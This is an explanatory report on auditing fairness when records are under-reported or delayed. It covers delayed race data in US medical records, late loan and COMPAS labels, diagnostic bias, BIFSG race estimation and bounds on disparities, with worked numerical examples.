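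The obvious correction, dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate, brought the number of predicted hot spots in most districts close to the truth, but the model often put them in the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each had eight crimes, and by chance victims reported two in one square and none in the other. Dividing by the reporting rate of 0.13 gives about 15 crimes in the first square and zero in the second. To fix this, an auditor would need a reporting rate for every square, which no realistic survey could supply. Surveys also tend to record where victims live, which may not be where the crime took place.

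Akpinar and colleagues found no simple link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate in Bogotá, unlike the pattern for street trees in New York. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a below-average reporting rate of 17%, but the rate was also below average in Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the poorest group reports least.

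The simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it, but it varies reporting rates by district, which some later work does not. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a study of Baltimore, applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. A simulation with a uniform reporting rate can't show hot spots moving from districts with low reporting rates to districts with high ones.

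### Newer ways to correct or check for under-reporting

Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, built the correction into the prediction model. The model estimates each neighbourhood's reporting rate from characteristics such as poverty and unemployment. In four US cities, this made predictions fairer but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because nobody has a record of all the crimes that occurred. The Bogotá survey also suggests that poverty may not predict reporting well in some cities.

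A stronger approach uses a small amount of reliable data to correct a large amount of biased data. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million reports to New York's 311 service with 1.04 million ratings by city inspectors. They removed inspections that a report had probably prompted, because those would cover the same neighbourhoods as the reports. Their predictions were 5.3 times more correlated with the inspectors' ratings than predictions from reports alone. Among neighbourhoods in the same true condition, denser, richer, older and whiter ones reported more. This broadly agrees with Liu and colleagues, who used a different method. But the ratings cover only 5 of the 139 types of incident, so the predictions for the other 134 are harder to check.

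Without reliable data, a method can at best suggest where to look. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas and used 1.8 million crime records to find areas with similar patterns. They then flagged areas whose reports differed most from those of their closest matches, for instance in timing or type of crime. They stress that a flag is a reason to investigate, not evidence of under-reporting, since an unusual area may have unusual crime. The method could also miss under-reporting that affects all the similar areas equally.

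An auditor can test any such method by hiding cases on purpose. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) estimates how many crashes involved an animal from the circumstances of each crash, then subtracts the number that the police recorded as animal crashes. The paper validates this method by relabeling 25%, 50% or 75% of the confirmed animal crashes as ordinary ones and checking whether the estimate recovers the gap. If 8% of crashes involve an animal and the test hides half of them, the method should give a gap of 4 percentage points. A bank could do the same by setting some known loans to zero. Passing would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the loans that lenders fail to report may differ from those the auditor hides.

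Sometimes the best option is to check whether a zero is true. *Collecting data when missingness is unknown* (Wu, Dahlem and colleagues, 2023) considers a hospital with a fixed budget for checking whether patients really lack a condition that their records don't mention. The method estimates how much each patient's prediction would change if the zero were false, then picks the most valuable set of checks within the budget. In tests on simulated and real hospital data, this improved predictions faster than checking at random. The method doesn't estimate how likely each zero is to be false, so it may spend money confirming zeros that were almost certainly right. An auditor who wants to reduce a disparity should also check a random sample of zeros in each group to estimate directly how often they are false.

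## Measuring reporting delay and the error it causes

If records are timestamped, an auditor can repeat an old comparison using only the data available at the time, and measure how much the result differs from the one based on complete data. This is especially useful when group membership is recorded late, because an analyst comparing groups has to leave out everyone whose group is unknown.

### Rebuilding an earlier assessment

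Gosciak and colleagues used this method on race in medical records, but it works for any file that keeps the date of each entry:

1. Choose a cohort and a period, such as everyone registered at a clinic in the first quarter of the year.
2. Note whether each person had the outcome in that period, such as a diagnosis of high blood pressure. These answers stay fixed from here on.
3. For each person, work out the reporting delay for group membership, *t*₁ − *t*₀ (the date it became available minus the first date on which the clinic could have recorded it).
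4. Pick a series of assessment dates, such as the end of the quarter and every three months after that. For each date, keep only the people whose group was available by then, and calculate each group's rate.
5. Compare the first set of rates with the last.

Because the outcomes are fixed, a group's rate can change only when the analyst is able to identify more of its members. Let rate(*j*, *r*) be the share of group *j* with the outcome, among the members identified by date *r*. Then

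prevalence error of *j* = rate(*j*, last) − rate(*j*, first)

disparity between *j* and *k* on date *r* = rate(*j*, *r*) − rate(*k*, *r*)

disparity error = disparity on the last date − disparity on the first date

A positive prevalence error means the first assessment was too low. The disparity error equals the prevalence error of *j* minus that of *k*.

Here is an invented clinic with 1,000 people in each group:

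| | Identified at first | With a diagnosis | Identified in the end | With a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 100 (20%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |
| Group B | 800 | 200 (25%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

Group A's prevalence is five points below group B's in the first assessment and five points above it in the complete one. The prevalence error is 10 points for A and zero for B, so the disparity error is 10 points. If the clinic had acted on the first assessment, it would have sent extra help to the wrong group.

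The error comes from the 500 people in group A who were identified late. Of these, 200 have a diagnosis, or 40%, compared with 20% of those identified promptly. In general,

prevalence error = share identified late × (rate among the late − rate among the prompt)

which here is 0.5 × (40% − 20%) = 10 points. Group B also had late members, but they had the same rate as its prompt ones, so leaving them out did no harm. An auditor who measures only how long each group waits therefore can't tell whether the delay distorts anything. Equal delays can still produce a disparity error if the late members are unusual in one group and typical in the other, and unequal delays can produce none.

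### What late race data did to US health figures

Gosciak and colleagues studied 5,310,700 adults in the American Family Cohort, whose records come from more than 1,000 family practices in all 50 states. They set *t*₀ to the date when the patient's date of birth first appeared or the date when the practice first supplied any patient's race, whichever was later. Including the second date keeps the time before a practice collected race from counting as delay. They set *t*₁ to the date of the first entry that fitted a federal category of race or ethnicity. Entries such as "declined" or "unknown" did not count, nor did "not Hispanic" on its own.

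By this definition, race arrived late for 73% of the patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half.

For the main test, the researchers took 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018 and rebuilt the assessment at regular intervals. When the quarter ended, 41% of these patients had no race on file, well below 73% because many delays were already over. For example, a patient whose race took four months to arrive in 2015 counts as delayed, but an analyst in 2018 could have included her. Gosciak and colleagues warn that a routine quarterly assessment would probably discard most patients. Their own cohort doesn't support a claim that strong, but losing 41% of patients is still a serious problem.

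They compared five groups (American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic and White) on six outcomes. The average prevalence error was 2.15 percentage points, with large differences between outcomes:

| Outcome | Average prevalence error (points) | Average disparity error (points) | Comparisons that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.81 | 0.57 | 7.2% |
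| High blood pressure diagnosis | 1.49 | 1.05 | 6.0% |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.64 | 5.0% |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 | 10.8% |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 | 14.0% |
| HbA1c (blood sugar) test | 4.78 | 1.34 | 13.8% |

The first assessment underestimated the HbA1c testing rate for White patients by 5.34 points, or 38% of the true rate. The rate was too low by between 3.6 and 5.6 points in every group, so much of the error cancelled out when the researchers compared groups. The errors for electrocardiograms varied more, at 1.07 points for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 5.00 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, so the gaps between groups changed more.

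The last column gives the share of comparisons, over repeated resampling of the data, in which the first assessment put the wrong group ahead. Some of these reversals probably matter little, since a gap close to zero changes sign easily. The errors also had no consistent direction, which is a bigger problem for an auditor. First assessments usually understated the gaps in depression and high blood pressure, but more often overstated those in diabetes and depression screening. An auditor therefore can't correct an early figure by assuming that the true gap is always larger.

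The average prevalence error was at least as large in 37 states as it was nationally, though in California it was only 1.20 points. In Arkansas, the first assessment showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. With three more years of race data, the gap for the same quarter was more than 5 points, and the two groups' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

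At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Part of this error is due to chance. If a practice has 20 patients in some group, five of whom have diabetes, and promptly records race for a random 10 of the 20, the first estimate will still miss the true 25% by more than 10 points about 30% of the time. Either kind of error, random or systematic, gives the practice's manager a wrong figure, but only a systematic error would recur in the same direction every quarter.

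Gosciak and colleagues chose the first quarter of 2018 partly because its average delay was high. Delays distorted the figures for early 2017 much more than those for early 2019, where they made little difference. The 2.15 points are therefore better read as the error in a bad period than as the typical error.

Still, the problem returns every time an organisation repeats the assessment. When the researchers simulated all four quarters of 2018, each new quarter began with incomplete race data. A health agency could wait for the data to fill in, but then it would respond late to any real disparity. Michigan's Medicaid programme ties payments to reducing disparities, and Gosciak and colleagues point out that providers could benefit from delays, deliberately or not, if the first figures look better. Estimating the missing race data from names and addresses only partly reduced the errors.

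### Which patients were identified late

The patients with delayed race data were older, visited the doctor more and were less healthy:

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| White | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Visits per year | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| High blood pressure | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| Had an HbA1c test | 17.7% | 28.2% |

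These figures mean that race was reported late for about 75% of White patients and 67% of Hispanic patients. An auditor might expect the opposite, because people often assume that data on minorities will be worse.

The health differences in the table are probably somewhat too large. The table counts a condition if it appears anywhere in a patient's record, and the delayed patients' records started more than a year earlier on average, which left more time for a diagnosis to appear. The 2018 cohort is a fairer comparison because it covers the same three months for everyone. The pattern held there too, with a higher rate in the complete data than in the first assessment for 29 of the 30 combinations of group and outcome. If 41% of White patients were identified late, as in the cohort as a whole, the formula above implies that the rate of HbA1c testing was about 13 points higher among White patients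 identified late than among those identified promptly.

### What might have caused the delays

Gosciak and colleagues had de-identified records and could not question the clinics, so they could only look for signs of each possible cause.

Some patients may not want to give their race at first. The researchers looked at patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to an actual category, and found only small differences in the proportion who were White. They take this as a sign that reluctance does not matter much. The check is evidence against reluctance as the reason White patients waited longer, but it is weak evidence of how much delay reluctance causes overall. These entries also don't reliably identify reluctant patients, because a reluctant patient may leave the question blank and a receptionist who forgot to ask may enter "unknown".

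A clinic may open a record at a registration visit and fill in the rest at the next visit. To test this, the researchers measured the delay from the second date attached to each patient's date of birth instead of the first. The share of patients with a delay fell by around 20 percentage points. This is the most informative of the checks, and it suggests that incomplete registration explains many of the delays but leaves most unexplained.

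Delays varied with the electronic records system. Patients at practices using the most common system made up 54% of those with a delay and 45% of those without, so about 77% of patients on that system had a delay, compared with 70% of everyone else. Replacing it would therefore be unlikely to solve the problem. Practices that use the same system may also be alike in other ways, such as their size or how they register patients. Following practices before and after they change systems would be a better test of whether the software causes delays.

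Sicker patients generate more paperwork, and staff may delay reporting by putting off the less urgent parts. This explanation fits the finding that patients with delayed reports were less healthy, but Gosciak and colleagues did not test it separately.

The dates also need care because they show when information reached the registry that collects the practices' data, not when a practice recorded it. Some practices send their updates, while the registry fetches updates from others at intervals. If a patient's date of birth and race arrive in the same batch, the measured delay is zero, however long the batch took. If the date of birth goes out in a quarterly transfer and a nurse enters the race the next day, the measured delay is about three months. These dates suit an audit run from the registry, but a practice that wants to improve its own recording should use the dates in its own system.

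Gosciak and colleagues' "complete" assessment also excludes the about 11% of patients who never had a usable race on file. Evidence from the same source of records suggests that patients who report late differ from those who never report. Late reporters had more diabetes than prompt ones, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found unusually little diabetes among White patients whose race was absent from their medical records. An auditor who used late reporters as a stand-in for patients who never report could make the estimate worse.

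Finally, the study treats the diagnoses as complete and covers only delays in recording race. If diagnoses are also recorded late, the first assessment has a second source of error.

### Why recent delays look short

An auditor who calculates the average delay for each year will often find that it has been falling, even if nothing has improved. This is because the auditor can calculate a delay only once it is over, and among people who joined recently, only the short delays are over.

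Suppose that a clinic always records race immediately for 40% of new patients, after six months for 30% and after 18 months for the other 30%. The true average delay is 7.2 months. An auditor who looks at three batches of 100 patients would find this:

| Joined | Race on file | Average delay among those on file |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months ago | 100 | 7.2 months |
| 12 months ago | 70 | 2.6 months |
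| 3 months ago | 40 | 0 months |

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate delays during an outbreak, such as the time from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of it. With *right censoring*, the analyst knows that a person is still waiting, whereas with *right truncation*, people enter the data only when the wait is over, so those still waiting are missing. Dropping censored cases turns censoring into truncation and makes the estimated average delay too short.

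If *f*(*d*) is the true probability of a delay of length *d*, and *F*(*T*) is the probability that a delay is over within the time *T* available so far, then a truncated dataset shows

P(delay = *d* | delay is over) = *f*(*d*) / *F*(*T*)

In the batch that joined 12 months ago, 70% of delays have been completed (*F*(*T*) = 0.7), so six-month delays make up 0.3/0.7 = 43% of completed delays but only 30% of all delays. Analysts can correct for this by including the division by *F*(*T*) in the distribution they fit.

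An auditor of group membership usually has an easier option, because the patients with blanks are still in the file. The auditor can keep them as "still waiting after three months" and use the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool for censored data that Charniga and colleagues mention. At each point in time, it calculates the fraction of people still waiting and under observation whose value was recorded then. In the example, this gives the true figures. Of the 300 patients, 120 have their race recorded at once, which leaves 60% waiting. The newest batch has been observed for only three months, so it then drops out of the calculation. At six months, 60 of the remaining 120 patients have their race recorded, which halves the share waiting to 30%. At 18 months, only the oldest batch is left, and its last 30 patients have their race recorded, so the share falls to zero.

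The method assumes that recent patients will take about as long to report as earlier ones did. If some patients never report, the share who have not reported levels off above zero.

Gosciak and colleagues kept only patients whose race had been recorded by early 2024, so their data are truncated. This probably matters little for their main cohort, which had almost six years for race to be recorded. Race was on file for 99.85% of its patients after three years. The early-2019 cohort had about five years, so truncation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement from 2017 to 2019. For a cohort from 2023, though, the same procedure could make delays look much shorter than they were.

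### Labels that arrive late

Labels can also arrive late. When a bank approves a loan, it doesn't yet know whether the borrower will repay it. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, defines default as being at least 90 days behind on a non-mortgage debt 24 months after applying. With that label, an auditor working in December 2026 can't evaluate any decision made after December 2024.

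Reporting delay affects some fairness measures and not others. The selection rate requires only the model's decisions and group membership, so the auditor can compute it the same day. The true positive rate also requires knowing who repaid, which, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, can mean waiting until the end of the loan. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing between models while they are in use. The method updates its estimate of fairness after every prediction if fairness means equal selection rates, but has to wait for the labels if fairness means equal true positive rates. Its estimate of accuracy has to wait for the labels in both cases. A bank that monitors its model monthly may therefore be tempted to rely on selection rates alone.

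Waiting does not produce labels for the applicants the bank refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with the case where the decision-maker sees labels only for accepted people and has to estimate the rest.

Bad outcomes often become known before good ones. If a label records whether a borrower defaults within 24 months, a lender may know of a default in the third month but must wait the full 24 months to know that a borrower hasn't defaulted. An auditor who uses every label as soon as it is available will therefore overestimate the default rate. To avoid this, the auditor should include only loans that are at least 24 months old, whatever their outcome.

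ProPublica's file on the COMPAS score broke this rule by keeping people if they had been followed for two years *or* had already reoffended. In that case the error raised the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants by similar amounts, but it could easily have created a disparity. Take two groups of 1,000 borrowers, in each of which 10% default within 24 months. Of group A's loans, 800 are at least 24 months old, but the bank began lending to group B more recently and only 200 of its loans are that old. Half of the eventual defaulters among the newer loans have already defaulted. Under ProPublica's rule, the file contains:

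| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Older loans, defaulted | 80 | 20 |
| Older loans, did not default | 720 | 180 |
| Newer loans, already defaulted | 10 | 40 |
| Default rate in the file | 90/810 = 11% | 60/240 = 25% |

The groups are equally likely to default, but group B appears more than twice as risky in this file. A model trained on it could learn to refuse members of group B.

The COMPAS data also show why late labels distort some measures more than others. Barenstein found that the score had rated 62% of the wrongly included reoffenders as high risk, compared with 63% of the correctly included ones, so removing the wrongly included group hardly changed the true positive rate. Precision, the share of people rated high risk who went on to reoffend, fell from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, widening the gap from 4 points to 6. It fell because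 precision depends on the proportion of reoffenders in the data, which the error had raised. Another model could easily give higher scores to people who reoffend quickly than to those who take longer, and the error would then change the true positive rate too.

### Estimating a disparity before the labels are in

An auditor who can't wait can at least calculate how far the missing labels could move the result. Loans that are still running are right-censored, like patients whose race has not yet arrived. Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, developed fairness measures for data of this kind and tested them on four datasets. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2023) adds two extreme scenarios, one in which the event happens immediately to everyone still under observation and one in which it never happens to any of them. The paper applies them to how well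 a model ranks people within each group, but they are easier to follow with default rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 12 | 10 |
| Repaid | 78 | 60 |
| Still running | 10 | 30 |

If every running loan defaults, the default rate is 22% for group A and 40% for group B, so B's is 18 points higher. If none defaults, the rates are 12% and 10%, so B's is 2 points lower. Both scenarios assume that running loans turn out the same way in both groups. If they can turn out differently, B's rate could be anywhere from 12 points lower than A's to 28 points higher.

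A narrower answer requires a guess about each pending case. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the model's own probabilities. A borrower to whom the model gives an 80% chance of repaying counts as 0.8 of a repayment and 0.2 of a default until the real label arrives. In their tests, this recovered the true positive rate in some real settings but only partly corrected precision. They did not compare protected groups. The method's error depends on how accurate the probabilities are, which is a weakness in a fairness audit. If the model underestimates how often people in group B repay, the interim estimate will repeat the mistake that the audit is supposed to find.

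### When one group's diagnoses come later

The clearest measurements of how late labels affect fairness come from medicine, where a patient gets a label only after a test for the disease. If doctors test one group less often, its members are diagnosed later, and a model trained to predict diagnoses within five years underestimates the group's risk.

Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, simulated 50,000 patients, a fifth of whom belonged to a group that doctors tested less. In each period, a patient in the early stage of the disease had a 5% chance of being tested in that group and a 10% chance otherwise. At those rates, and ignoring progression to a later stage, doctors would find 23% of early cases within five periods in the less-tested group and 41% among other patients. An ordinary model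 underestimated the less-tested group's risk. With equal testing, that group would have had 1.34 times as many diagnoses as the model predicted. Removing group membership from the inputs only lowered the ratio to 1.30, because the labels were still wrong.

Their correction uses the stage at which doctors find the disease. A group that doctors test rarely will have more of its cases diagnosed late, once the symptoms are obvious. The method works as follows:

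1. It assumes that everybody moves from healthy to early to late disease, never backwards, and that only a test shows a person's stage.
2. From the dates of negative tests and the stage at each diagnosis, it estimates how often each group is tested and how quickly the disease progresses.
3. For each undiagnosed person in the less-tested group, it estimates the probability that they would have had a diagnosis by now if doctors had tested them as often as the well-monitored group.
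4. It uses those probabilities to fill in some of the missing diagnoses, and trains the model on the result.

This brought the ratio to 1.01 in the simulation, but the method is sensitive to its assumptions. When the test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio was still 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the less-tested group, the method overcorrected to 0.90, because fast progression and infrequent testing both lead to late-stage diagnoses.

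Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then predicted chronic kidney disease among 123,460 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They estimated that after five years 58% of those with the disease had a diagnosis, compared with 80% of those who also had diabetes. Diabetes made by far the largest difference to testing, multiplying the odds of a urine test in any six months by about ten. Women had 31% lower odds of a test than men. People who were not White had 49% higher odds than White people, possibly because of other illnesses that the analysis did not include.

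The ordinary model underestimated risk more for people without diabetes (a ratio of 1.55) than for people with it (1.13). The correction reduced both ratios to 1.01. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knows who had undiagnosed kidney disease. The researchers checked the corrected model against labels that their own method had filled in, so a good result was likely even if some of the assumptions were wrong. Testing a random sample of undiagnosed patients would check the model independently.

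Late diagnosis may also be linked to differences in model errors between men and women. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Time to Diagnosis* (2020) trained models for 29 conditions on records from up to three years before each diagnosis, without including the patient's gender as an input. For some conditions, such as Crohn's disease, the gap in model performance between men and women followed a pattern similar to the gap in their time to diagnosis. This does not prove that the wait caused the errors, since a disease with different symptoms in women could be harder for both doctors and models to recognise.

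## What to do when group membership arrives late or never

The invented clinic from the delay example has 2,000 patients and has recorded the group of 1,300 of them. Among these, 20% of group A and 25% of group B have a diagnosis. Once the remaining records arrive, the rates will be 30% and 25%. If the clinic has to report this month, the auditor has six options:

| Option | What it assumes | What it costs |
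|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nearly everyone's group arrives eventually | Months or years in which nobody acts on a real disparity |
| Publish now and revise later | Readers will notice the revision | Someone may act on a wrong first figure |
| Weight the people already identified | The clinic records groups as it did for an earlier cohort | A complete older cohort with dated entries |
| Estimate race from names and addresses | Among people with the same name and address, race makes no difference to the outcome | Little money, but hidden errors, and it classifies people without asking them |
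| Follow up a sample | People who answer resemble people who don't | Staff time and a margin of error |
| Change the question at intake | Staff will ask and patients will answer | New forms and training, with no help for past patients |

A sensible default is to publish early with a date for revision, follow up a random sample of unidentified patients, and improve intake. Estimating group membership from names and addresses is most useful where an organisation can't ask people.

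### Publishing and revising

Waiting for missing group membership data reduces error, but slowly. In the main cohort studied by Gosciak and colleagues, the average prevalence error had fallen below 0.1 percentage points after three years. They urge researchers to recompute old disparity assessments as the data arrive, much as statistical agencies revise their economic growth figures.

A first figure should therefore come with the date of the data, the share of patients whose group is on file and the date of the next revision. The size of past revisions is also useful. If the gap between groups A and B has typically moved by 6 points between the first and final versions, a first gap of 4 points is weak evidence of which group is ahead. As in the test of delay, the revision should use the same patients and outcomes as the first figure.

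### Weighting the people already identified

With an older cohort whose data have filled in, an auditor can learn which kinds of people the clinic identifies late. People of those kinds who are already on file then count for more. If πᵢ is the probability that the clinic has identified a person like *i* by this stage, the rate for a group is

Σ (*Yᵢ* / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ)

where *Yᵢ* is 1 for a diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the group's identified members. Statisticians call 1/πᵢ an inverse-probability weight.

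Suppose that at this stage last year, the clinic had identified a third of group A's patients with a diagnosis and four-sevenths of those without one. Each identified patient with a diagnosis now counts as 3 people, and each one without counts as 1.75. Group A's 100 identified patients with a diagnosis therefore count as 300 people and its 400 without one count as 700, which gives the correct rate of 30%.

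The older cohort also helps when the chance that a person's group is missing depends on the group itself (MNAR). The auditor knows nearly everyone's group in that cohort, so they can estimate that chance separately for each group.

The weights are misleading if recording has changed. If the clinic improved its intake this year and promptly identified 80% of group A, whatever their diagnosis, it would have 240 patients with a diagnosis on file and 560 without. The unweighted rate of 30% would then be correct. Applying last year's weights would change the counts to 720 and 980 and raise the rate to 42%.

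Adding up the weights across all groups would catch this error, because the total should be roughly the number of patients whose group will eventually arrive. Here the total would be 2,700 for a clinic with 2,000 patients (1,700 for group A, and 1,000 for group B if its recording stayed the same). Passing this check doesn't prove that the weights are right. The weights also become unstable when πᵢ is small, since at 2% one patient counts as 50, and they can't represent people whose group never arrives.

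This kind of weighting is standard in surveys, but Gosciak and colleagues did not test it on delayed race data. The only correction they tried was BIFSG. Their records could be used to test weighting by learning the weights from the 2017 cohort, applying them to the first assessment for 2018, and comparing the results with the complete figures. The sharp fall in errors between early 2017 and early 2019 suggests that weights can go out of date quickly.

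### How BIFSG estimates race

BIFSG stands for Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It adds first names to an older method, BISG, which uses only surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) and *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) both describe the calculation. For a person with surname *s*, first name *f* and location *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

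P(*r* | *s*, *f*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*f* | *r*) P(*g* | *r*) / (the same product summed over all races)

With two groups and invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Look up the surname in a Census Bureau table. Of the people with this surname, 60% are in group A and 40% in group B.
2. Look up the first name. It belongs to 2 in 1,000 people in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B.
3. Find the share of each group's members who live in this neighbourhood. It is 1 in 10,000 for group A and 4 in 10,000 for group B.
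4. Multiply. Leaving out the common factors, group A gets 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 and group B gets 0.4 × 1 × 4 = 1.6.
5. Divide by the total of 2.8. The person has a 43% chance of being in group A and a 57% chance of being in group B.

The multiplication is valid only if surname, first name and location are unrelated among people of the same race. Marriage can break this assumption. If a woman takes her husband's surname, it reflects his race instead of hers, as *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out. The paper shows that the resulting bias in a group's average is the product of three quantities: how many women have a married surname typical of another race, how much less likely the method is to assign them to their own race, and how much their outcomes differ from those of other women of their race. If any of these is zero, there is no bias from this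 source.

To calculate a group's rate, the auditor counts each person in proportion to the probability *pᵢ* of belonging to it:

weighted rate = Σ *pᵢYᵢ* / Σ *pᵢ*

For example, four patients might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of belonging to a group, and the first and third have a diagnosis. Weighting each patient by that probability gives the group a diagnosis rate of (0.9 + 0.2) / 1.9 = 58%. If only the first two patients are members, the true rate is 50%. With four patients the difference could be chance, but a similar error can persist with millions.

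### Why the estimates are biased

An auditor can use each person's probability of belonging to a group as a weight, or assign people to a group when their probability passes a cut-off and drop everyone else. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out the bias of each method.

They illustrate the cut-off method with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only where people live, and uses a cut-off of 50%, counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B. The first and last rows below use their loan approval rates, and the middle row is invented:

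| Approval rates | True gap (A minus B) | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100% for both groups, poor area 0% for both | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Rich area 80% for A and 70% for B, poor area 30% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |
| Rich area 70% for A and 80% for B, poor area 20% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The cut-off exaggerates the gap in all three cases because it treats differences between neighbourhoods as differences between groups. Weighting is exact in the top row, where neighbours have the same approval rate whatever their group. It understates the gap in the middle row, where group A has a higher approval rate than its neighbours from group B, and overstates it in the bottom row, where group A has the lower rate.

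Write *Z* for the information used to guess the group, such as name and address. In a large sample with correct probabilities, the bias of the weighted rate for group *u* is

−E[Cov(1{S = *u*}, *Y* | *Z*)] / P(S = *u*)

If members of the group have the outcome more often than non-members with the same name and address, the covariance is positive and the weighted rate is too low. The weighted rate is unbiased if *Z* fully determines the outcome, for example when a model decides on loans using only information that the auditor also uses to estimate race. A medical diagnosis is unlikely to meet that condition.

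Chen and colleagues then studied about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. The public data have no names, so the researchers estimated race from location alone. The cut-off method overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement generally grew.

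Such errors can have legal consequences. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics argued that the method overstated the disparity. In small-business lending, according to *STRATA* (2025), Greenwald and co-authors found that errors in estimated race biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

### Why more data may not settle the question

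An auditor who relies on names and addresses usually has two files, one with names, addresses and outcomes, and another, such as a census table, with names, addresses and race. Neither shows outcome and race for the same person. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that many different disparities then usually fit the data equally well.

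Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and neighbourhood. The census table implies that 60 are in group A and 40 in group B, and the bank approved 50 of the 100. All 50 could be from group A, which gives approval rates of 83% for A and 0% for B. Or the bank could have approved ten people in group A and everyone in group B, which gives rates of 17% for A and 100% for B. The disparity could therefore be anywhere from 83 points in A's favour to 83 points in B's. The weighted method gives both groups a rate of 50%, which is only one of many possibilities. Adding a million applicants in the same proportions would not narrow the range.

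In general, the share of people with proxy value *z* who are both in group A and approved must lie between

max{0, P(A | *z*) + P(approved | *z*) − 1} and min{P(A | *z*), P(approved | *z*)}

The auditor calculates these limits for each combination of name and address, then adds them up to get the range for the whole dataset. The result is a partial identification set, which contains every disparity that the data can't rule out. It narrows when the proxy predicts group or outcome well. For example, if 95 of the 100 applicants were in group A, the group's approval rate would have to be between 47% and 53%.

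Kallus and colleagues applied this to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. The ranges all contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. BISG might give narrower ranges because surnames add information, but the data had no surnames, so they couldn't test this. In data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers, a stronger proxy for race, were enough to show that a dosing algorithm correctly recommended high doses less often for Asian patients than for others.

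When group membership is only late, the range applies just to the people whose group is still missing, so it shrinks as records arrive.

### BIFSG on delayed records

Gosciak and colleagues tested whether BIFSG could correct the early assessment of their 2018 cohort. It distinguished Hispanic patients from others well (AUC 0.94), but was much weaker for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (AUC 0.68).

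The average prevalence error fell significantly for all six health outcomes, though the improvement was small for some. The average disparity error fell significantly for only three: diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests. BIFSG often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for White patients, so the new errors did not cancel out when the researchers compared groups.

Making each group's rate more accurate can make the comparison between groups less accurate. Suppose the first assessment puts both groups' rates 2 points too low, so the gap between them is correct. If BIFSG then corrects one rate exactly and leaves the other 1 point too high, the average prevalence error drops from 2 points to 0.5, but the gap is wrong by 1 point. An auditor should therefore test how well a method of estimating race reproduces past disparities, as well as how often it guesses a person's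 race correctly.

### Following up a sample

At the invented clinic, 700 patients have no group on file. The clinic could contact a random 140 of them, or one in five. On average it would find 100 members of group A, 40 of them with a diagnosis, and 40 members of group B, 10 of them with a diagnosis. Each stands for five people. Adding them to the patients already on file gives

group A: (100 + 5 × 40) / (500 + 5 × 100) = 30%

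group B: (200 + 5 × 10) / (800 + 5 × 40) = 25%

Both rates are right, without assumptions about surnames or last year's patients. Group A's rate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to show that the first figure of 20% was wrong but too large to be sure which group has the higher rate. The method also depends on people answering. If the sickest don't reply, the sample repeats part of the original problem, so it is better to follow up persistently with 140 people than to send a single email to 700.

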